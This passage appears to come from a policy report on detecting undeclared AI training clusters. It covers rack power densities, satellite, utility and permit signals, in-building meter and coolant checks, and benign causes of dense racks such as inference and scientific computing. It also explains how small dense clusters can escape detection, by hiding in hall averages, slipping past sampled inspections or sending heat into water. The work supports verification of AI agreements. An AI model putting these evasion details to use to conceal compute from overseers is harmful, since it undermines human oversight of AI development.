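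| AMD Helios | 72 | No settled figure | Announced |
| Google Ironwood | 64 | About 70 kW (estimate) | In use at Google |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | Up to 144 per system, over more than one rack | No settled figure | In use at Amazon |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 over 16 racks | About 35 kW on average (estimate) | Shipped |

The 600 kW figure for Nvidia's Kyber rack is uncertain. Nvidia showed a mock-up of the rack in 2025 and planned to ship it in the second half of 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*). The research firm SemiAnalysis has since reported a delay to 2028 because of problems with a circuit board (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia replied that its "roadmap is intact" but did not address the reported delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts'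 of Vera Rubin*). A version that Nvidia showed in 2026 seemed to hold about half as many chips as the 2025 mock-up, so the finished rack may draw much less than 600 kW.

Some very high figures are for the power a rack can support, not the power it draws. Dell's IR7000 rack can supply and cool up to 480 kW, according to TweakTown's *Dell IR7000 with Direct Liquid Cooling*, and one configuration holds 144 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If that configuration needs as much power per chip as a GB200 rack does, it will draw about 265 kW, or 55% of the limit.

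Above a few hundred kilowatts, delivering electricity becomes as hard as removing heat. Existing racks distribute power internally at about 50 volts. SemiAnalysis calculates that 600 kW requires around 12,500 amps at that voltage, compared with about 750 amps at 800 volts. Nvidia estimates that a one-megawatt rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kg of copper bars, and that its power shelves would take up 64 rack units, more than the height of the rack. Nvidia therefore plans to use 800 volts and has exhibited a design with the power equipment in a separate cabinet beside the chips. In a hall built this way, the cabinet that takes power from the building might contain no AI chips.

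### Kilowatts per H100-equivalent

Dividing an H100 server's rated power by its eight chips gives 1.275 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts before cooling. Ratings overstate what a busy server draws, but they make it easier to compare generations.

The GB200 rack can perform 360 petaFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, according to Nvidia. (One petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second.) Its speed with 16-bit numbers, the format behind the usual definition of an H100-equivalent, is half that:

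360 ÷ 2 = 180 petaFLOP/s

180 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 182 H100-equivalents

132 kW ÷ 182 ≈ 0.73 kW per H100-equivalent

A more conservative estimate assumes each chip is as fast as those in Nvidia's B200 servers. The rack then performs 162 petaFLOP/s, equivalent to about 164 H100s, and draws 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent. Either way, the GB200 needs roughly 40% less power than H100 servers for the same amount of computing.

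The power a Vera Rubin rack draws per H100-equivalent depends on the number format. Nvidia lists the rack at 288 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, equal to about 291 H100s at 0.78 kW each, which is slightly more than for the GB200. At 8 bits it lists 1,260 petaFLOP/s. An H100 reaches about 2 petaFLOP/s in that format, so the rack is equal to about 630 H100s at 0.36 kW each. Nvidia has put most of the new chip's extra speed into low-precision arithmetic, so a developer who can train in those formats gets far more computation from each kilowatt.

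Nvidia's projections for training suggest that the 8-bit figure is more accurate for new models. The company expects Vera Rubin to train a very large model in the same time as the GB200 with a quarter as many chips. Each Vera Rubin chip accounts for about 1.7 times as much rack power, so the total power would fall to around 43% of what the GB200 needs, compared with 49% in the 8-bit calculation.

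For inference, the gap between raw speed and useful work can be much larger. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) reports that Nvidia measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from Vera Rubin as from the GB300 when the racks ran AI agents. An analyst can't use that ratio to estimate training capacity.

Advertised speeds can also cause large errors. Nvidia advertises 3,600 petaFLOP/s for the Vera Rubin rack, but this figure is for 4-bit inference and assumes that the chips can skip some of the multiplications. Dividing it by the H100's 16-bit speed would give more than 3,600 H100-equivalents, about twelve times the correct number. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 server lists 32 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, which also assumes skipping and is double the speed without it.

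The next table applies these conversions to a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, using rated power and rounding up to whole racks.

| Hardware | Racks needed | Total power | Rated density of a full rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 32 | 1.28 MW | 41 kW |
| GB200 | 6 | 0.73 MW | 132 kW |
| Vera Rubin, 16-bit | 4 | 0.78 MW | 227 kW |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit | 2 | 0.36 MW | 227 kW |

Newer hardware makes the cluster harder to notice on the building's electricity bill but much easier to notice on a rack's meter. It also fits the cluster into fewer racks, which an inspector who reads only a sample is more likely to miss. If an inspector reads a random tenth of the racks in a very large hall, the chance of reading at least one of the cluster's racks is about 97% for a cluster of 32 H100 racks, 47% for six GB200 racks and 19% for two Vera Rubin racks. Reading every rack therefore becomes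 more important as AI racks become denser.

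## Getting a density reading from outside and inside a building

Measuring the power density of every rack requires access to the building. From outside, an analyst can estimate the building's electricity use and heat output, but a megawatt produces the same heat whether eight racks use it or 170 do. An outside estimate can therefore give at most an average density, and a small AI cluster can easily go unnoticed in that average.

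### How eight AI racks disappear in an average

Suppose a data hall has 200 ordinary racks at 6 kW each, and its owner adds eight AI racks at 130 kW each, which is close to the planning figure for a GB200 rack.

200 × 6 kW + 8 × 130 kW = 2,240 kW

2,240 kW ÷ 208 racks ≈ 10.8 kW per rack

The eight racks use 46% of the hall's power and provide roughly 1,300 to 1,450 H100-equivalents. But the hall's average of 10.8 kW per rack is slightly below the mean in the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, and a hall full of recent ordinary servers could have the same average. The owner would have to install 48 AI racks to raise the average to 30 kW. The hall would then draw about 7.4 MW, approaching the size at which its cooling equipment might reveal it even without a density reading.

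Comparing the same hall's load over time is more promising. The eight racks raise the load by 87%, which an electricity company could easily notice on a monthly bill. In a building that already used 10 MW, though, they would add only about 10%.

### Cooling equipment and satellite images

A data center's heat has to leave the building, so analysts who study satellite images look for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what computing sites of three sizes need with what ordinary American commercial buildings have.

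| Site's load | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² and 3% of smaller ones |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 kW | Packaged air conditioners | On 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

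The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, nearly all of them below 18,500 m². At 3%, well over 100,000 of these smaller buildings have a cooling tower. But a 10 MW site stands out because of the size of its equipment. A site of that capacity fits in about 2,000 m², and a tall row of towers on the ground beside such a small building is unusual.

The evidence for a 10 MW limit comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the four was a university cluster.

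Four sites are too few to establish a limit. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the perfect score is based on, or how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers. They acknowledge that the limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

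Some very large sites lack the usual cooling plant. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, lists an Amazon campus at New Carlisle with about 1 gigawatt of computing equipment that is cooled with outside air and has no external cooling units. A campus that size is easy to identify in other ways, but a small building with the same design would lack the most useful sign. Epoch AI's *Methodology* predicts that this design will become less practical as density rises. It also relies on rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation as signs.

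When the cooling units are visible, Epoch AI counts them and their fans to estimate the power of the computing equipment inside. About 80% of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Dividing such an estimate by the number of racks the building could hold gives a rough average density. At the spacing in eco's guide, a 2,000 m² building would hold about 430 racks, so a 10 MW load would mean about 23 kW per rack. An error of 1.4 times would put the density anywhere from 17 to 33 kW, even if the rack count is right. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

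The rack count is hard to check once the roof is on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests estimating the number of rows from pictures of the foundations. This can't work for a server room in an existing building, which may have no visible signs. According to the report, satellite images are better for following construction than for finding sites from scratch. Epoch AI's experience supports this, since its researchers recognised Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon had data centers there.

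Infrared images measure heat directly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls them particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, but notes that an owner could pump the heat into a large body of water. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images, published one of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. It shows which chillers and transformers were working, which can help an analyst tell a busy site from an idle one.

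A thermal image can't give the density of a rack. Each pixel covers about 12 m², more floor than two racks need at eco's spacing, and most of the heat appears at the chillers rather than above the racks that produced it. The heat from a bitcoin mine is also no different from the heat from an AI cluster.

### Electricity records and permits

Utility records can reveal much smaller sites than satellite images can, if the computers have their own meter. AI clusters tend to run day and night, so their load factor (average load divided by peak load) is high. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, Parshall found only six with a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. A cluster of 16 H100s in an otherwise empty unit would therefore look odd. The test is of little use in a data hall, because ordinary servers also run all night.

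A cluster behind a larger building's meter is harder to find. Parshall tested a simple screen that flags any meter whose monthly energy use rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. He added the load of a 16-chip cluster to records from 804 real meters, most of them on campuses. In buildings that used one to five times as much power as the cluster, the screen missed an estimated 17–26% of clusters. It missed a larger share in some groups of buildings, often because the building's own use fell or varied with the seasons.

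The eight racks in the example would probably trigger this screen, since the hall's original load was only 1.15 times theirs. But the alert would look the same as one caused by a new tenant with ordinary servers. The screen also gave false alarms on 17 of the 804 meters, or about 2%, when no cluster had been added. At that rate, it would flag about 20,000 of the 943,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 25 kW.

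Detection also depends on how far the meter is from the computers. In another test, Parshall added a 16-chip cluster to recordings from the Caltech campus and looked for the jump in load when it switched on. At the main supply of one building, with a load of up to about 250 kW, his detector found at least 98% of these jumps, with no more than 2.5 false alarms a week. On a section of the campus network about five times as large, even a more sensitive setting found at most 24%. At the supply for the whole campus, which is more than 20 times as large as the building's, the detector did no better than chance on the total load, though it did better when all the chips were on one of the supply's three phases. Wasil and colleagues had warned that coarse energy data might reveal only large violations, and in this test a small cluster became much harder to detect as the metered load grew.

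A large power load is not enough to identify AI either. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They also cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, most of which were probably doing ordinary computing at the time.

Permits can help an analyst find a building and estimate its planned power. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Business Insider used public records requests for these permits to map data centers across the United States, according to Site Selection's *Investor Watch* (2025). Generator capacity is a rough guide to the load, but Epoch AI warns that some sites have far less backup power than their peak load.

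What owners build can differ from their permits. The Federation of American Scientists report describes aerial photographs from April 2025 that showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had permits for 15. Even accurate documents seldom include details about anything smaller than a hall. The data center company Khazna announced 20 halls of 5 MW each for a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A 5 MW hall could hold a thousand racks at 5 kW or 38 racks at 130 kW.

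*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) combines these clues in a model that screens facilities for AI. The model uses rack density, power capacity, size, type of cooling, liquid cooling and the energy used by everything except the computers. The paper measures each screening rule by its enrichment, which is the share of facilities with documented AI use among those the rule selects, divided by the share among all facilities. If 30% of the selected facilities and 10% of all facilities had documented AI use, the enrichment would be 3. The paper uses the model to find likely candidates, not to determine whether a given facility is an AI site. The model also needs a density figure for each facility, which nobody is likely to have for an undeclared cluster.

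### Lessons from illegal crypto mines and cannabis farms

Electricity companies have years of experience finding large, steady loads that people try to hide. The closest match to a hidden AI cluster is an illegal cryptocurrency mine, where specialised computers run continuously to earn digital coins. Parshall gives several examples. In 2018, the public utility in Chelan County, Washington, found mines in homes by looking for sustained jumps in electricity use. In Russia, inspectors are likely to visit a flat that uses more than 30–40% of its building's electricity.

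Malaysia's national electricity company, TNB, detected 5,133 cases of electricity theft through smart meters between 2021 and 2025. That figure includes all kinds of theft, not just mining, and nobody knows what share of thieves TNB caught because the total number is unknown. Large amounts of mining can continue despite such searches. Russia's energy ministry estimated in 2026 that illegal mines in the North Caucasus were using 300 MW, according to a TASS report that Parshall cites. About 11,500 clusters of 16 H100s would use that much power, including cooling.

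Better data are available from a campaign against cannabis farms in British Columbia, where growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. The electricity company BC Hydro used about 9,000 devices to compare the power entering parts of its network with the power reaching customers' meters, and looked for places where some was missing. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20–40 kW, about the same as a 16-chip AI cluster. BC Hydro eventually cut the annual theft by more than 80%. This is impressive for loads of that size, but the remaining theft could still have powered up to about 800 farms.

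An AI operator would be harder to catch for at least two reasons. BC Hydro was looking for electricity that nobody had paid for, which it wouldn't find at a company that pays its bill. Many of the mines were also in homes, where a 26 kW load stands out because it is more than 20 times the 1.2 kW or so that a typical American household averages. In a data hall, about four ordinary racks draw that much.

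None of these searches measured density. A cannabis farm can spread 30 kW of equipment over several rooms, and the utility would see the same load as from a single 30 kW rack. The searches are good evidence that utilities can find unexplained electricity use, but they don't show that anyone can find a dense rack from outside.

### Records and meters inside the building

An inspector with access to the building can look at individual racks. Scher and Thiergart note that countries could begin physical inspections of data centers immediately, without new technology, if the owners or their governments let inspectors in. Several people may hold the relevant information, and each can answer a slightly different question.

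| Source | Who usually has it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Meters on the rack's power strips | The tenant or the company's IT staff | What the rack draws at the time of the reading |
| Meters on the circuits feeding the rack | The building operator | The same draw, independently of the tenant's equipment |
| Lease or power order | The landlord and the tenant | How much power the tenant may use, and when that changed |
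| Breaker and busbar ratings | Facilities staff or the electrical contractor, and labels on the equipment | The most power that the wiring should carry |
| Coolant flow and temperature | Facilities staff | How much heat the liquid removes |
| Floor limits and delivery weights | The building owner, the structural engineer and the carrier | Whether the floor can support a very heavy rack, and whether one arrived |

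Meters are the best source, but they are easy to misread. Most racks have two power feeds so that the servers can keep running if one fails, and the two normally share the load. An inspector who reads the meter on only one feed will see about half the true draw. For the imaginary tenant's rack with two H100 servers, that would be less than 8 kW instead of 15.5 kW.

Another common mistake is to leave out the factor of 1.73 when calculating three-phase power, in which three live wires share the current. For modern servers, the power is approximately the voltage between two of the wires times the current in each wire times 1.73. A rack that draws 24 amps at 208 volts therefore uses about 8.6 kW, but without the 1.73 the result is 5 kW, which is a normal density. A rack that is idle between jobs draws much less power than a busy one, so it is better to ask for several weeks of readings than to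 rely on a single visit. Staff also sometimes move equipment without updating the list of which circuit feeds which rack, so the inspector should trace the cable for any rack that matters.

Breaker ratings give a ceiling. American practice keeps continuous loads at or below 80% of a breaker's rating, so a 60-amp three-phase circuit at 415 volts can supply about 34.5 kW:

1.73 × 415 volts × 48 amps ≈ 34.5 kW

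A 130 kW rack needs four of these circuits, plus another four if it has full backup. Adding up all eight would give 276 kW, more than twice the rack's maximum. Even so, eight circuits leading to one rack are a strong reason to look inside it, because a rack of ordinary servers rarely needs so many.

A busbar is a metal rail that supplies a whole row of racks, so its rating, like the building's total load, doesn't show how power is divided among them. A 400-amp busbar at 415 volts can continuously supply about 230 kW. That is enough for 20 racks at 11.5 kW each, or for one AI rack at 130 kW and 19 ordinary racks at about 5 kW each. The breakers in the boxes that connect each rack to the busbar are more informative.

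Leases often cover a caged area with several racks, so dividing the contracted power by the number of racks gives only the average per rack. Tenants often order more power than they need, so a sudden increase in an order is probably more informative than the order's total size, particularly if the number of racks stays the same.

### Pipes, floors and a walk through the hall

Liquid-cooling pipes show that a rack, or a cooling unit in its rear door, can use liquid. They don't show that it draws a lot of power, because a landlord may install pipes throughout a hall before any dense racks arrive. The flow and temperature of the liquid are much more useful:

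Heat removed in kW ≈ 4.2 × flow in litres per second × temperature rise in °C

If 2.7 litres of water per second enter a rack and leave it 10°C warmer, the water is removing about 113 kW. The inspector can use this figure to check the electricity meters, since it comes from different instruments. The usual error is to attribute heat from several racks to one, because a single pumping unit often serves a whole row. The calculation also omits heat removed by fans, and its result is slightly too high if the water contains antifreeze.

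Weight can point to the newest AI racks. A GB200 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and stands on roughly 0.7 m², so it puts about 2 tonnes on each square metre. American engineers commonly design office floors for around 250 kg per square metre, averaged over a larger area. Putting such a rack upstairs in an office building would probably require a structural engineer's advice and perhaps steel plates to spread the load, so the engineer's report or the carrier's delivery note could be a useful lead. But racks full of hard drives or batteries can also weigh more than a tonne. Floor loading is a poor way to find older AI hardware, since four H100 servers weigh only about 520 kg without the rack. It is also little help in a purpose-built hall with a strong floor.

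An inspector walking through the hall can see things the records leave out, such as new racks, coolant hoses or thick bundles of copper cable. How full a rack looks is a poor guide to its power density. A single server with eight of Nvidia's Rubin chips can draw 28 kW, while a cabinet packed with cable connections may use almost no power. Hot exhaust air can also mislead, because its temperature depends on the airflow as much as on the power. A 2.5 kW server warms the air by the same amount as a 10 kW server if it moves a quarter as much air.

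Once the inspector can open the rack, the server labels are a better test than density. A label usually gives the server's model, from which the inspector can work out the type and number of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's version of a physical inspection, inspectors count the chips and install security cameras to make sure the chips stay where they are. In a large hall, rack density is mainly useful for deciding which racks to open first. In the example above, sorting the 208 racks by measured power draw would put the eight AI racks at the top.

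This works only if the list of racks is complete. The hall's total load can help to check that, because the rack readings should add up to the power entering the hall's distribution system, apart from small losses in the equipment between them. Suppose the operator's software covers the 200 ordinary racks but not yet the eight new ones. The readings will add up to 1,200 kW, while the hall's meter shows at least 2,240 kW. Losses of 2% would explain about 45 kW of the difference. Losses of that size could hide one missing rack of H100 servers, but not a missing GB200 rack.

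## Checking what else could explain a dense rack

Once meters show that a rack draws 30 kW or more, an inspector has to consider whether it could have a use other than AI training. Engineering firms, banks and bitcoin miners all use dense equipment. So do companies that run trained AI models (inference), and in 2026 data center operators named inference as often as training as a reason for their densest racks.

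### Databases, supercomputers and bitcoin machines

Donnellan and colleagues asked operators which types of application were driving the highest-density equipment in their data centers. Respondents could choose more than one.

| Application | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company software, such as databases and accounting systems | 61% | 59% |
| Scientific and engineering computing | 26% | 27% |
| Virtual desktops | 21% | 22% |
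| Mainframes | 19% | 21% |
| Training of generative AI | 20% | 21% |
| Inference with generative AI | 14% | 21% |
| 3D rendering and video | 8% | 8% |
| Other machine learning | 8% | 7% |

The question behind the first row concerns the densest equipment in each respondent's own facility, and a quarter of facilities have no rack that reaches 10 kW. An operator at one of those facilities might have been thinking of a database rack that draws 8 kW, so the first row doesn't mean that databases fill most dense racks.

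The pattern at different densities is more useful. In 2026, scientific computing and AI training were more common than company software only above 50 kW. A year earlier, Uptime Institute put the crossover at 60 kW, although the mix began to shift towards them above 30 kW. The lower crossover in 2026 may mean that AI is spreading into less extreme racks, or it may just reflect the wider bands in the 2026 report, which groups everything from 50 kW upwards.

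A rack running company software can be power-dense without any AI chips. For example, 32 well-equipped servers draw about 1 kW each when busy, or 32 kW in total. Few such racks reach that level, because most servers are less powerful or are idle for much of the day. Servers like these can't explain a 130 kW rack, which would need about 130 of them, because even a 52-unit cabinet has room for only about fifty of the thinnest standard servers.

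Scientific computing can reach much higher power densities. Engineers who simulate car crashes or oil reservoirs often buy servers that fit four to a chassis two rack units tall. Ten of these chassis hold 40 servers in less than half a rack and would draw about 40 kW at 1 kW per server. The American government's Frontier supercomputer used about 21 megawatts across 74 cabinets in a 2022 benchmark test, or roughly 285 kW per cabinet. Frontier gets most of its speed from AMD chips that can also train AI models, so an inspector who finds a smaller machine of this kind in an engineering firm can't rule out AI training from the server labels and would need to know what software the machine runs.

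Bitcoin mining is easier to check. Uptime's list has no category for it, perhaps because few miners want to pay for a data center's backup power. But their equipment is dense. The Antminer S21, a common air-cooled mining machine, uses about 3.5 kW, so nine on one set of shelves draw more than 30 kW. Its chips can perform only the calculation that mining requires, so the model name on the case is enough to rule out AI.

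### Inference draws level with training

Inference rose from 14% to 21% in a year, while training rose by one point. The question had 685 respondents in 2025 and 648 in 2026, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the seven-point rise. A change in who answered could explain part of it.

Over the same year, the share of facilities with at least one dense rack grew from 19% to 24%. Donnellan and colleagues found that most of the increase was at 50 kW or more, where they name scientific computing and AI training as the leading drivers. They don't publish the applications at the facilities that gained a dense rack, so inference may not have caused the increase, even though the timing fits.

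The two AI rows also overlap. Respondents chose nearly two applications each on average, and one cluster can run inference during the day and fine-tune a model at night. If every operator who named inference also named training, 21% of facilities would have AI among the drivers of their densest racks. If none did, the figure would be 42%. Only 24% of facilities have a rack at 30 kW or more, so if the true figure is anywhere near 42%, some must be running AI on racks below 30 kW.

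The latest survey no longer supports the argument that AI in a company's densest racks is somewhat more likely to be training than inference. An inspector could have made that argument before 2026.

### How dense inference racks are

Published figures for inference racks range from about 10 kW to 150 kW. The highest are in McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies*, which gives 30 to 150 kW per rack for inference and 100 to 200 kW or more for training. By McKinsey's figures, every inference rack would count as dense.

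Uptime Institute (2025) surveyed operators in early 2025 and got more mixed results. It asked those who hosted AI to estimate the average density of their inference and training racks separately.

| Estimated average density of AI racks | Inference (75 respondents) | Training (71 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 kW | 20% | 20% |
| 11–15 kW | 9% | 10% |
| 16–20 kW | 15% | 10% |
| 21–30 kW | 20% | 14% |
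| 31–50 kW | 19% | 20% |
| Above 50 kW | 17% | 27% |

About 36% of the operators who hosted inference reported an average above 30 kW, compared with 47% of those who hosted training. McKinsey's figures also suggest that training is denser, but the difference here is modest, and with samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in six. More than half of each group reported an average of 30 kW or less, and one in five of the operators who hosted training reported less than 10 kW.

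The survey is now almost two years old, and Nvidia's 120 kW racks were only beginning to reach customers when operators answered it. Uptime Institute has since run two more surveys that cover AI. The *Feb. 2026 AI Infrastructure Survey* (2026) had 1,141 respondents, and the *2026 Data Center Operations and AI Survey* (2026) asked operators about cooling and rack density in their AI deployments. Only Uptime's clients can see the detailed results of both. An agency that plans to inspect buildings should buy them, because no free source compares the two kinds of rack as directly.

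The lowest figure comes from Equinix. According to MarketBeat's account of the company's fourth-quarter 2025 earnings call, chief executive Adaire Fox-Martin told investors that AI deals averaged about 10 kilovolt-amperes (kVA) per cabinet and were 33% denser than other deals, which implies about 7.5 kVA for the others. For modern servers, a kVA is close to a kilowatt. These seem to be the amounts that tenants contracted for, in which case the actual draw is probably lower still.

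### Why the figures disagree

Equinix's average may cover many racks that contain no AI chips. A company that rents space for an AI project also needs storage, network equipment and ordinary servers, and it may put these in separate cabinets. A small share of very dense racks is then enough to produce the average that Fox-Martin gave. Suppose that all the other cabinets in these deals are at 7.5 kVA and the AI racks are at 130 kVA:

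7.5 + *share* × (130 − 7.5) = 10

*share* ≈ 2%

One AI rack in every 49 cabinets would be enough to bring the average to 10 kVA, or one in 13 if each AI rack held four H100 servers and drew about 40 kVA. The average is therefore consistent with either AI hardware spread thinly over many cabinets or a few racks as dense as any in the industry.

Equinix had 11 liquid-cooled installations in that quarter and reported closing more than 4,500 deals. A rack far above 40 kW needs liquid cooling, so such racks were probably involved in well under 1% of deals. But one installation could include dozens of racks, and the figure excludes air-cooled racks at 30 or 40 kW.

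McKinsey writes mainly about the largest cloud companies, which buy AI hardware by the rack and design new halls around it. Its density range runs roughly from a rack of three or four H100 servers to one of Nvidia's GB300 racks. A bank that adds two AI servers to an existing hall has no reason to pack them so tightly. McKinsey also notes that a company can divide inference into tasks that run independently, often on older hardware.

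Uptime's table is the best of the three sources for an inspector in an enterprise data center or a colocation hall, because it covers those kinds of building and is about the AI hardware itself. Equinix's figure is more useful for estimating the average density of an AI tenant's whole space, which might be only a third higher than a neighboring tenant's.

### How much hardware a company needs for inference

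Another way to judge what is normal is by how much text companies process, which AI developers measure in tokens, or short pieces of words. In a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, 37% of respondents used between 1 and 10 billion tokens a month on average, and 30% used more than 10 billion.

Ten billion tokens a month sounds like enough to fill a data hall. But a rough calculation suggests that one server could handle it. Producing or reading a token takes about two operations for each parameter that the model uses. For a medium-sized model with 70 billion parameters, on H100s that achieve 20% of their top speed:

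10 billion tokens ÷ 2.6 million seconds in a month ≈ 3,900 tokens per second

3,900 × 2 × 70 billion ≈ 0.55 petaFLOP/s

0.55 ÷ (0.989 × 20%) ≈ 3 H100s

An eight-chip server, which Nvidia rates at 10.2 kW, would cover this with spare capacity for busy hours. At 100 billion tokens a month, the company would need around 28 chips on average, close to the 32 in a full rack of H100 servers. So a company running a model of this size would start to need a dense rack at about that volume. For a model that uses ten times as many parameters per token, the threshold would be nearer 10 billion tokens a month.

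This makes dense inference racks plausible for heavy users of AI, but not for the typical company in Deloitte's survey. Many respondents also get some or all of their tokens from cloud services, which add no load to the racks in their own buildings. But demand is growing quickly. By 2028, 61% of respondents expect to use more than 10 billion tokens a month, and Deloitte expects use above 100 billion tokens a month to triple. One reason is the spread of reasoning models, which generate long stretches of intermediate text before they answer.

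An inspector can apply the same arithmetic to a particular building. Suppose a company with 200 employees says its 130 kW rack runs an internal chatbot. With a medium-sized model, the rack could handle several hundred billion tokens a month, or more than a billion per employee. The company would need a better explanation, such as outside customers or a much larger model.

### Training by companies with nothing to hide

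Some dense racks in commercial buildings are openly used for training. Five of Equinix's 11 liquid-cooled installations were in New York City, and according to MarketBeat, Fox-Martin said these installations supported financial firms with work such as training algorithms. A dense rack in a city centre is therefore not necessarily doing inference. A bank may prefer to keep training near its data and staff.

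Such cases are becoming more common. Uptime Institute's *No single hosting model dominates AI training* (2026) reports that more organizations than before say they train AI, and that they do so in several types of facility. Their reasons include control over where their data is held and access to suitable infrastructure.

Most of this training is probably fine-tuning or work on small, single-purpose models, far below any limit that governments have discussed. There is nowhere to register it yet, so much ordinary business activity counts as "undeclared training".

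### Whether inference makes dense racks ordinary

Dense racks become a less reliable sign of training as more companies use them for inference, because inspectors get more false alarms. If companies instead spread inference hardware out at about 10 kW per rack, a 130 kW rack still stands out.

Evidence suggests that the lighter kind is more common in commercial buildings. In Uptime's 2025 survey, half of the operators who ran inference said that being able to use existing infrastructure was one of the main influences on where they put it. Existing halls seldom have the power or cooling for very dense racks. TeleGeography warns that many data centers can't accommodate such equipment without difficult changes, even though many colocation companies advertise that they are ready for AI. In Uptime's survey, only about half of the operators who hosted AI had upgraded their power distribution for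 it.

Cost is one reason to leave a hall as it is. McKinsey estimates that converting an older site costs a colocation company $4–7 million per megawatt, so making room for a single 130 kW rack could cost around $500,000 to $900,000. A company that needs only two AI servers can avoid this expense by putting them in separate racks.

A 451 Research survey also suggests that much AI runs on lighter racks. *Data center infrastructure is rapidly evolving to meet AI workload demands* (Liu, 2026) reports that 63% of 985 IT decision-makers said in late 2025 that their data centers already supported AI, whereas only 24% of facilities in Uptime's 2026 survey had a dense rack. However, the two samples may not be comparable. In the 451 Research survey, 49% of those who managed AI reported using two-phase immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a liquid that boils as it absorbs heat. This technology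 is still uncommon, so either the panel was unusual or some respondents misunderstood the question. A less surprising 44% relied on air cooling.

Uptime's 2025 figures allow a rough estimate of how the two kinds of inference compare. About 32% of operators hosted inference at the time. Applying the shares in the density table gives the following result for every 100 operators:

- 68 hosted no inference.
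- About 20 hosted inference at an average of 30 kW or less.
- About 12 hosted inference at an average above 30 kW.

Light inference was therefore nearly twice as common as dense inference. But 12 in 100 is still high compared with the 19% of facilities that had any dense rack that spring. This suggests that more than half of the facilities with dense racks may already have been using some of them for inference, though the comparison is loose because the figures come from different samples and an operator may have several facilities.

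Light inference has the larger effect on how a hall looks, and it explains why 69% of facilities still have a typical rack below 10 kW after several years of rapid growth in AI. But if an inspector already knows that a rack is dense, the relevant comparison is with other dense racks, and inference is now one of the most likely explanations.

### How fast dense inference is growing

Recent data from rented halls show strong demand for AI, though not all of it is for inference and not all of it requires dense racks. About 60% of Equinix's largest deals in the fourth quarter of 2025 were for AI. By the second quarter of 2026, the "vast majority" were, according to Commercial Observer's *Data Center Giant Equinix Ups Its 2026 Forecast Behind Robust Q2* (2026). In that quarter, new bookings, measured by the annual revenue they will bring, were 23% higher than a year earlier. In the third quarter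 they rose by 35% to a record $533 million, as Equinix (2026) announced in October.

Bookings are an imperfect guide to hardware, since Equinix also mentions rising prices. They also mix several uses of AI. A summary of the July call by VectorShift (2026) lists four:

- companies that run openly available models on their own hardware to reduce the cost of each token
- AI that has to stay under a particular country's control
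- large batches of work, including both training and inference, on liquid-cooled equipment
- inference in or near cities for users who need a quick response

At least three of the four involve inference, but the summary mentions liquid cooling only for the large batches, where training and inference share a category. That overlap is the worst case for an inspector, because a very dense rack in such a hall could be running either.

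Dense racks now have more varied innocent explanations, as individual tenants show. Groq, which sells inference on chips it designs, opened its first European site in an Equinix data center in Helsinki, according to Equinix (2025). The shipping company Maersk chose Equinix for its first liquid-cooled AI installation, in Frankfurt, according to AllMind's *EQIX Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Liquid-cooled racks at a shipping company would have been a good reason for an inspection a few years ago.

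Forecasts for the whole industry also show inference growing faster than training, but they are less informative about ordinary buildings. McKinsey expects worldwide power demand for inference to grow by 35% a year, from 20.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 93.3 gigawatts in 2030, and demand for training to grow by 22% a year, from 23.1 to 62.2 gigawatts. It also expects the largest cloud companies to own or lease about 70% of American data center capacity, so most of the new inference hardware will probably go into large halls where dense racks are already common. McKinsey warns that more efficient chips, smaller models and limits on new power connections could together reduce the growth of inference to 4–7% a year.

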